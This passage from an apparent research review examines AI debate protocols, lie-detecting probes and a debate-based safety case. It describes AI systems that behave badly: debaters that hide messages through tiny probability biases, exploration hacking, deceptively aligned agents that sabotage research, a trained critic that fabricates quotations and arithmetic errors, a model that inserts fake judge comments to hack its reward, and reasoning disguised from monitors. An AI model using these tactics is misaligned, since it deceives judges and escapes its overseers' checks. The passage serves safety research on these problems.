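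The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, picking a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one. The robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use in their proofs with a single prover is a special case.

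Over three levels with ρ = 4, Bob catches a false conclusion in at least one of every 64 runs on average, so in about 300 runs he would catch it at least once with 99% probability. An Alice who answers every subclaim correctly always wins, however many times the debate is repeated. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should also make training more stable than when Bob has to adapt to a particular Alice.

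But repetition can harm an Alice who makes honest mistakes. If she is right about the conclusion but wrong about one of the 66 papers, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching that mistake at least once in 300 runs. If he catches it, a rule that counts any loss as proof of dishonesty would wrongly classify her as dishonest.

The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments by ruling out the structure they usually have. In Barnes and Christiano's construction, all 1,024 statements must be true, so one hidden error ruins the argument. Bob can object to this sensitivity without looking for the error, but a sound argument with the same structure would also lose.

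### The limit on black-box human judgment

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgment as a black box, as the earlier proofs with oracles do. If an argument has d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at each step, a judge must ask people at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. For three levels, ρ = 4 and 90% reliability, that is 52 questions. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the judge sees all the subclaims and can talk to Alice without limit. It assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different.

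The proof finds a group of questions that the judge is unlikely to ask but whose answers, if reversed, would reverse the conclusion. It then compares two versions of human judgment that differ only in their answers to those questions. The two versions look identical until the judge asks one of those questions.

The bound applies to each individual argument, so better debate rules can't avoid it. The paper therefore concludes that progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. Real human judgment probably has regularities that the proof doesn't take into account. Someone who changed their mind about one expense in a budget would probably change their mind about similar expenses too, and the bound would not apply to a protocol that used such connections. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment, as the one-prover theorem for PSPACE would require, but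 leaves open whether some weaker assumption would help.

The lower bound restricts what the judge can learn about human judgment and keeps Alice's behaviour the same in both versions, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which is real. If Alice knew which answer people would reject and her activations showed it, someone inspecting them would have information that the theorem doesn't account for. If she didn't know, her activations would be the same in both versions.

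### Reading a belief when nobody can find the flaw

In the factoring example, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the flaw. What follows is an inference from that example, not a result from these papers.

A reliable reading of Alice's belief would expose the false conclusion in an ordinary debate, but it would add little to prover-estimator debate, where Bob already gives the budget a probability of 0. It could help more with the fragile arguments that both new protocols reject. The protocols can't distinguish a sound proof from an obfuscated one, but Alice may believe only the sound proof's conclusion.

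How much this would help depends on what share of fragile arguments are false. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of Alice's beliefs and her beliefs are always right. If half of 100 fragile arguments are sound, the probe lets through about 48 sound arguments and two or three false ones. If only ten are sound, it lets through nine or ten sound arguments and four or five false ones, so about a third of the accepted conclusions are false. The second case is probably closer to what would happen if training has taught debaters to use fragile arguments when they have nothing better.

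The judge would also be relying on Alice's opinion of the conclusion instead of a step that a person can check. A developer could reasonably use such a reading to decide which arguments to check in full, but accepting an argument because Alice believes it would mean trusting her on the question the debate was supposed to settle.

### Right verdicts and hidden aims

All these protocols are designed to produce the right answer. Holland and colleagues ask what else a debater can achieve while giving it. They separate the task objective, which here is winning the debate, from a latent objective, which is anything else the debater wants from the exchange. The debater maximises

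task performance + λ × latent performance,

where λ sets how much the latent objective matters. It considers only strategies that keep task performance above a given threshold. If many strategies meet the threshold, the debater can choose between them for its own purposes.

In one example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. It chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the judge was not asked to consider the cause.

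A debater can send a hidden message without making any false statement. Suppose a model has to return any one marked entry from a long list, and both halves contain marked entries. The model looks in the second half slightly more often to send a yes, and in the first half slightly more often to send a no. Every entry it returns is correct, but someone who knows the scheme and sees enough answers can work out the message.

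Holland and colleagues then analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary and Alice states the probability of a yes at each step. Cross-examination keeps the random draws fair, but it can't determine her probability exactly because both debaters estimate it from samples. The rules therefore have to tolerate small differences. Alice can use this tolerance by adding a tiny Δ to every probability if some hidden fact is true and subtracting it if the fact is false.

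The tolerance depends on the computation's Lipschitz constant, K. If K is 1, Alice can shift every probability by just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, with almost no effect on her chance of winning. If an unbiased computation would output yes 90% of the time, the theorem implies that Alice would win between 88.7% and 91.3% of the time with this bias.

The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T before levelling off, where Δ is the shift and T is the number of steps. With a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so this is only a rough guide to when the hidden fact becomes readable. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 50.04% of the time, a hundred tosses are too few to detect the bias, but several million are enough.

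This result covers all the information an observer could in principle extract from the transcript, even if the judge never notices it. A person wouldn't notice a bias of 0.04 percentage points, though another model that knew the scheme could recover the message. The bridge example is closer to how a debater might influence a person, but the theorem doesn't measure that kind of influence.

The cases also differ in what a lie detector could find. When Alice shifts a probability, she lies under the cautious definition, but a detector would have to pick up the tiny difference between the number she states and her own estimate. When she selects true evidence about the bridge, she makes no false statement for it to detect.

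As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias, so a window of W steps lets Bob detect biases √W times smaller than he could from one step. By the theorem, Alice's chance of winning is at most 1 in 150 if the bias is large enough, while an unbiased Alice defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time.

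The window must cover at least 256 steps before this theorem applies to any of the biases that Alice could previously use with almost no penalty. The window would also have to grow in proportion to the debate's length to keep the disclosure small in longer debates, and a larger window gives the verifier more work. Holland and colleagues say that the check limits the strategy they studied but doesn't make the transcript safe in general. For example, Alice could raise her probabilities on odd steps and lower them on even ones in a prearranged pattern, so that the average error stayed near zero.

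*Unexploitable search* describes a similar problem for open-ended work such as coding and research advice. Many solutions may satisfy an honesty requirement, and over time a misaligned model can exploit its freedom to choose among them. The post proposes adding a zero-sum game whose equilibrium removes the benefit of exploiting that freedom.

### From winning debates to a safe system

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what else developers would have to establish before they could rely on debate. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The argument has four steps:

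1. Training has made the agent good at debate, to the point where neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent just as a lie does. They want to show that errors are rare, whatever the agent believes.

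The first step could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Bob might know a strong counterargument but never use it because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Developers would need evidence that the debaters weren't giving up reward like this, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. They admit that nobody knows how to get one. One suggestion is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly drops, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

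The second step uses an imagined process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each path. Running it would take far too much computation, but debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers. Developers then have to show that this holds despite obfuscated arguments, and that the full process would itself find the truth. Occasional mistakes by human judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. The model that simulates human judges might also misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

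Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, has another gap. Alice can define a term differently in different subclaims, as Bob did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim won't notice. Cross-examination avoids this problem. In prover-estimator debate, Alice must give her final evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, which stops her from adapting that evidence but doesn't commit her to one meaning in the steps above. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

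The third step relies on continuing to train the agent during deployment. Debaters argue about every answer and action, and developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. An agent that behaved well only until its release would therefore face the same incentives afterwards.

For the fourth step, the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, but argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent could fit into one run.

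Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. Each run averages only two errors, but a hundred runs would total 200, and a model could make most of them in one important run without raising the average. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate. They also list an unresolved threat from misleading but technically true statements that add up over a long period.

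They don't think developers could make a strong case with current techniques. They limit the sketch to settings where it takes many errors to cause serious harm, because retraining after a single disastrous error would come too late.

Here, developers examine the model's internals to find out whether they can trust its training, whereas in Hubinger's proposal debaters inspect each other to win an argument. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect exploration guarantees to require new methods for looking inside the model. They also suggest adding a separate safety argument based on understanding its internals, so that the overall case doesn't depend on debate alone.

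With exploration guarantees, developers don't have to define or detect scheming. They only have to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward. But a deceptively aligned model might debate as well as it can because winning protects its other aims. Such a model gives up no reward, so it would satisfy the guarantee, and the safety case would then depend on continued training to keep it behaving as intended. Where that isn't enough, Buhl and colleagues hope that interpretability could help developers find the situations in which the model would behave differently.

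## Experiments with language models that debate and question each other

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play close to perfectly. Experiments with language models show what happens when they don't, and how much a judge can learn from the debaters' text alone. Only some of these experiments involve lies. A model told to defend a false statement may not know that it is false, and most researchers didn't check whether it did.

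### Questioning a model until it contradicts itself

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another about a factual claim. The examinee answers a trivia question, for instance by stating that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner, which has no answer key, generates questions about the claim and can follow up on the replies for up to five turns before it labels the claim correct or incorrect. Examiners generated six or seven questions on average. In two of the three pairings, the same model played both parts under different instructions.

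The most accurate method had ChatGPT examine each of its own claims three times and reject any claim that failed at least two examinations. On one set of 1,000 questions, this method caught 84% of ChatGPT's false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. ChatGPT had answered about 46% of these questions correctly, so it must also have rejected roughly 15% of its true claims. Asking the model whether it was sure caught 36% of the false claims.

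The examinee in this test gave its best answer, so its errors were not lies. Cohen and colleagues looked for contradictions because they expected a false claim to conflict with the model's other statements. They also had models make up false answers on purpose, and ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of them. But the examinee was not rewarded for defending these answers, and some were absurd, such as a claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. A debater rewarded for winning would choose a more plausible falsehood and keep defending it.

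The method fails when a model's false beliefs agree with each other. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question wrongly. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. The model's answers correctly describe a cube, so an examiner looking for contradictions would find none. In the passport dispute, if Bob learned the two-week figure, the fee and the name of the form from the same outdated web page, further questions would only make him look more reliable.

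The examinee could also see its earlier answers, which made it easier to stay consistent. Questioning separate copies would remove that advantage, but it wouldn't expose a sincere mistake, since every copy has learned the same false facts.

### Unrelated questions after a lie

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested for lies specifically, counting a false answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked the same question normally. This shows that the model had the right answer available, but not that it intended to deceive anyone. Most of the lies came from models that the researchers had instructed or trained to lie.

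Direct questions were a poor way to detect lies. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases when the researchers followed up, and it never admitted lying when they asked, "Did you just lie?"

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore wrote 48 yes/no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Others were about simple facts, and the rest had no clear answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation that ended just after the suspected lie, so that no answer could influence another, which is the kind of independence cross-examination requires. A simple classifier then turned the 48 answers into a probability that the model had lied.

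Researchers trained a classifier to detect lies using about 1,800 lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then tested it on other cases without retraining. They measured its accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored above 0.99 on topics it had not seen in training. It also worked on most of the models they had trained to lie, but scored 0.46 on one of them.

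The results were weaker when nobody had told the model to lie. In one role-play, the model is a pet shop salesperson with a quota to meet, and a customer asks about the health of an unhealthy breed. Across 52 such scenarios, the classifier scored 0.76. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. It rose to 0.74 when the classifier used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its actual answers, but a judge who has only text can't see those probabilities. A debater's lies are probably more like the salesperson's than like an instructed lie about a capital city, because the debater and the salesperson both lie to achieve something.

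The method separates lies from mistakes. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying. It would therefore tend not to flag Bob as lying if he honestly relied on an old web page, whereas a search for contradictions might flag his error as a sign of lying.

But the detector's score also tracked how likely the model was to lie in later answers. It raised false alarms about models that had been told to lie but hadn't yet, and it missed some lies when the model was told afterwards to be truthful. Both sides in a debate are told to win, so the detector might also flag the debater defending the truth.

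The judge would find this evidence hard to assess. A judge can see that two statements contradict each other, but would need the classifier to interpret a pattern of answers to nonsense questions, and Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know why such questions work. An honest debater would have trouble contesting an accusation based on these answers. The best cut-off for calling something a lie also varied between settings, and choosing it requires labelled examples.

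Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Pacchiardi and colleagues expected more capable liars to give less suspicious answers to the questions about lying and about facts, so they hoped the questions without clear answers would still expose them. When they used only those questions and only the model's text, the score on the role-plays fell to 0.62.

### Debates judged by people

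Debate adds an opponent that gains from exposing a falsehood. In the early experiments with AI debaters, the questions often concerned a long text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises the results up to 2024. Debate beat consultancy, which uses a single expert, when the debaters had the hidden text. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

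Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject about which judges already had opinions. They recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of these judges accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Two GPT-4o debaters argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either debater. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time.

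Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. With a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for mainstream judges and about five for sceptical ones, though the five-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Much of the 15-point advantage arose because single advisers made mainstream judges less accurate.

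In the sessions with one adviser and no opponent, judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in about 75% of sessions when the adviser argued for it. The truth was easier to argue for even without a debate, although judges who started out wrong may have been less sure of their answers.

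Debate also reduced the judges' overconfidence, but not by enough to make their stated confidence very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while a judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25.

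*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, without giving it the answers. The claims concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which fits 38 and 53 judges out of 92. The improvement was statistically significant, but with so few judges the final figure is also compatible with guessing, which would be right half the time. Consultancy again brought no improvement.

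Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy better in this experiment. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only 28% of the pool were that confident, so developers who relied only on these judges would have to discard most verdicts.

Neither study establishes that the debater on the false side was lying, because the researchers assigned the sides and didn't measure what the debaters believed. In the 2026 study, the debater with the false claim kept up its story partly because the rules required it to argue from a false view of the whole topic. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

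Neither study tested cross-examination with separate copies. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges could ask a debater what it meant, but the debater had followed the debate and could adjust its meaning to suit the argument, as the people playing Bob did in the physics debates.

### Debates judged by weaker models

Developers would probably use AI judges for most of the verdicts needed for training. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost exactly as often as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5% when the researchers gave it a description of one of those judges, including the person's politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With or without such a description, though, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges on only about two-thirds of the claims, so a developer couldn't rely on it to predict their verdicts.

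The 2026 study found that debate could make a misinformed AI judge worse. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about each topic, it chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. When they instructed it to hold a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief the judge started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. An AI judge may keep such a belief only because it was instructed to, so these results don't show how hard it would be to correct a mistake the model learned in training.

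Some judges did badly even when they weren't instructed to hold a belief. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48% because the debates led it to abandon many of its correct answers.

Part of the explanation may be how much the debaters know. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker judge grade a stronger model's answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes that study as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stronger model may solve harder problems than the judge and still be poor at recognising its own mistakes.

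### Debaters who argue against their own answers

If lying is harder than telling the truth, a debater should do worse when it argues against its own view. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) by first identifying the debaters' own views. The researchers collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

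Four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each question five times, and the researchers took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any where at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145. The models debated these questions in pairs and argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When a model argues against an answer it gives this consistently, it comes close to lying under the cautious definition.

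All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. A judge could infer little about a single debate from even a lead of that size, because a debater arguing against its own view would still win more than a third of the time. A more skilled debater could also easily make up the difference. In these debates, for example, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 80% of the time when each argued both sides.

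Carro and colleagues had one model write arguments for and against its own view, then had a version of GPT-5 compare them without knowing which were which. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate stories, as it can in people, but they doubt that this applies to AI systems. A judge who took a clear, well-supported argument as a sign of sincerity would tend to pick the wrong debater.

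Models also sometimes abandoned their own view before the debate began. The researchers let them choose a side and sometimes described a judge who was likely to disagree with them. All four models switched to the judge's presumed side much more often with this description than without one. Letting debaters choose their answers, as in the original proposal, therefore doesn't ensure that they defend what they believe.

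Another possible explanation for the main result is that debaters did better with their own answers because the judge, Haiku, already agreed with them. When different models debated the same question, Haiku picked the same side about 85% of the time, which suggests that it often had a view of its own. The debaters also tended to resolve moral conflicts in the same way, for example by putting the law ahead of a promise, and Haiku may share these preferences. Separating the two explanations would require questions on which the debater and the judge disagree beforehand.

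Carro and colleagues also concede that their measure of belief is relatively weak. A model trained never to endorse breaking the law may give the same answer every time, whatever it represents internally. Checking for this would require examining the model's activations.

### Debaters trained to win

The debaters in these experiments were following instructions and had no training in debate, although debate is meant to be a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that training made debaters both more accurate and better at fooling the judge.

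The researchers use reinforcement learning, which changes a model so that it produces more of whatever is rewarded. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both parts. As Alice, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is correct by voting eight times. For example, if six votes are for "correct", Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The judge is not trained, and the researchers use the true answers only to measure progress.

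Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into her solutions. By 60% of the way through training, she did this almost every time. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, Alice no longer used this trick late in training, and her accuracy held steady. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

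Bob didn't become honest, even though his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but he received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end he rarely conceded. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and at other times he quibbled over the wording of the problem.

Bob behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem. He could see the solution, so these were probably lies, although the researchers didn't check the model's internal representations. Anyone could have refuted them by reading the solution, but the judge was easily swayed. Its verdicts became more reliable when Alice could reply, and her accuracy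 then came close to what it was with the stronger judge.

When Bob could write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited his critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions like this. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and others in which the debater in Alice's role became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

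In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and he learned to do this well. They also trained him to convince the judge of the correct verdict, but he improved only slowly, so knowing the correct verdict did not make him good at defending it. Irving and colleagues had likewise distinguished discovering a lie from refuting it.

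In the clearest test of deliberate deception, Kenton and colleagues told the players to mislead. Alice was instructed to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. They also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. At first he was vague and often missed Alice's obvious mistakes. Later in training he invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed him.

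The same training removed Alice's lies because she gained more by solving the problem, but it didn't correct Bob's because his made-up claims earned reward. A model may also stop following an instruction to lie much more readily than it gives up an aim it acquired in earlier training. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild for this reason and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. Neither player could question an earlier copy of the other or read its private reasoning, so the judge's only evidence about a player's intentions was what that player chose to write.

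## Tests of lie detectors that read a model's internals

A lie detector that reads activations would give a judge evidence that the debaters didn't choose to provide. Researchers have tested such detectors mostly on single models, outside debates. The detectors do very well on the kind of lie they were trained to detect, which is usually one the model tells because a prompt instructs it to. They do much worse on lies that arise in other ways, as the lies of a debater with its own aims would.

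### Building and scoring a probe

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built probes to find out how much access to a model an outside auditor needs. They used four open models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. Their examples came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies that Kretschmar and others released in 2025. They built each probe in four steps:

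1. They selected conversations in which a user asks the model whether a statement is true or false. A system prompt, which the model reads before the conversation, tells it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the prompt called for deception and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.
2. They ran each conversation through the model again and recorded the activations behind the reply. They averaged these over the whole reply and compressed the result for each layer into 256 numbers.
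3. They trained a small neural network to turn these numbers, along with the question and the reply, into a score for how likely the reply was to be a lie. The network did not receive the system prompt, which would have given the answer away.
4. They tested the network on statements that it had not seen in training, so that it couldn't succeed by remembering which statements went with lies.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, which Pacchiardi and colleagues used. It measures only how well a probe ranks lies above honest replies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To flag a particular reply, developers also need a threshold. They can run the probe on a set of honest replies and pick the score that only 1% of them exceed, which gives a false positive rate of 1% on similar replies. The true positive rate is the share of lies that score above the threshold.

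Results can depend heavily on how the threshold is set. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that their linear probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold (*Did you lie?*, 2026). After they corrected it, the probes caught only 73.2% of deceptive replies.

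Goyal and colleagues' probes performed better with access to activations. With 3,000 training conversations, the average AUROC was 0.90 without activations and 0.98 with activations from only the layer nearest the model's output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Probes given that single layer scored 0.92 after training on only 100 conversations, which was higher than the score without activations after training on 3,000.

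But many of these lies could be detected from the text alone. Probes that read only the text scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. A debate judge already reads the text, so a probe helps only through what it adds to the text. Full access to the activations raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Goyal and colleagues then ran the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In one, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model claims not to know an answer it knows. In another, the model is under similar pressure and picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In the third, the model says the opposite of what it has consistently said about itself.

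The probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on instructed lies, the kind they were trained on, to 0.67 on other kinds. When models picked a different answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on more instructed lies slightly lowered their average score on the other kinds.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The system prompt was not part of the probes' input, but it was part of the models', so the models' activations may have carried traces of it. This would explain why the Llama probe's performance fell least on the lies about self-description, where the prompt can also tell the model to lie.

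A probe trained on debates with assigned sides could have the same flaw. It might detect only that Bob is following an instruction he disagrees with. If so, it would fail once developers let debaters choose their own answers.

Other evidence supports this. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench tested Apollo's kind of probe and a classifier based on follow-up questions, and both were close to guessing in many settings. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) found that Apollo's kind of probe also did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies, and they often did worse than larger prompted models.

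### How often an alarm is right

Even if a detector stays accurate, most of its alarms can be false when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest replies. The table shows what would happen over 100,000 replies.

| Share of replies that are lies | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | about 9% |
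| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | about 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | about 99% |

The last row describes debates with assigned sides. One of the two debaters has to defend the false answer, so if both know which answer is right, half of their opening answers are lies. The judge also knows that exactly one debater is lying and can compare their scores. If the scores behave like random draws from lies and honest replies, the probability that the liar has the higher score equals the AUROC. That would be 99% for a familiar kind of lie, but only about two-thirds at the AUROC of 0.67 that Goyal and colleagues measured on unfamiliar kinds.

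The 99% in the table would not apply to a model that lies unprompted, because the organisers arranged for half of the answers to be lies. Nobody knows how often a model with its own aims would lie, but it would have reason to lie rarely. If debaters can choose their own answers and are allowed to agree, both could be honest in almost every debate.

The detector's 95% detection rate also comes from tests on lies that researchers already knew about, usually ones they had told the model to tell. If it caught only 5% of unprompted lies at the same threshold, and one reply in 1,000 was such a lie, about one alarm in 200 would be correct. The 1% false alarm rate could change too, because honest replies to simple questions may look different inside the model from honest arguments it makes to win a debate.

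A debate also gives the accuser many chances to find a false alarm. Suppose Alice makes 100 honest statements, each with an independent 1% chance of setting off the detector. There is a 63% chance that at least one will, and Bob can show it to the judge. The judge would do better to count each debater's alarms. If Bob lied in 20 of his own 100 statements, he would set off about 20 alarms, while Alice would average one. But if he told a single important lie, he would average about two alarms, and the judge could hardly tell him from an honest debater.

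### What a label has to establish

Researchers need reliably labeled examples of unprompted lies to measure how well a detector works on them. Smith and colleagues argue that no such examples exist yet. A "deceptive" label, in their sense, is a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and a false statement alone is weak evidence of either.

These tests are difficult partly because a model that seems to lie may only have learned a habit. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

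In one example from machine learning, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and a monitor did not catch this. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some people. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change the model's situation and see whether its behaviour changed as it would if the model were planning.

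Another difficulty is that a model may be role-playing, rather than trying to deceive anyone, if it thinks it is taking part in an exercise. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty test, looked like prompts they would get in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them implausible. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher had.

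A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. By contrast, after most MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing was enough to restore its usual identity. The Gemini result casts doubt on a common way of labelling lies, checking whether the model gives a different answer in another context. The model's belief may differ between the two contexts, so both answers could be sincere.

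People can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because they have a good idea of what it wants. Researchers usually don't know what a language model believes or wants. In a conversation, they also can't compare its words with its actions, because it only produces words. Debate gives the model an obvious reason to persuade the judge, which helps researchers identify its motive but doesn't show whether it believes what it is arguing.

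Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and conclude that each is useful but none seems sufficient alone. The simplest is to look for statements the model knows to be false and ignore its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and they think this approach might be promising. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a false line in a role-play should count.

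Researchers can also take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labelled as honest, so these labels can't show whether a detector would catch it. More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning, or may learn to disguise it.

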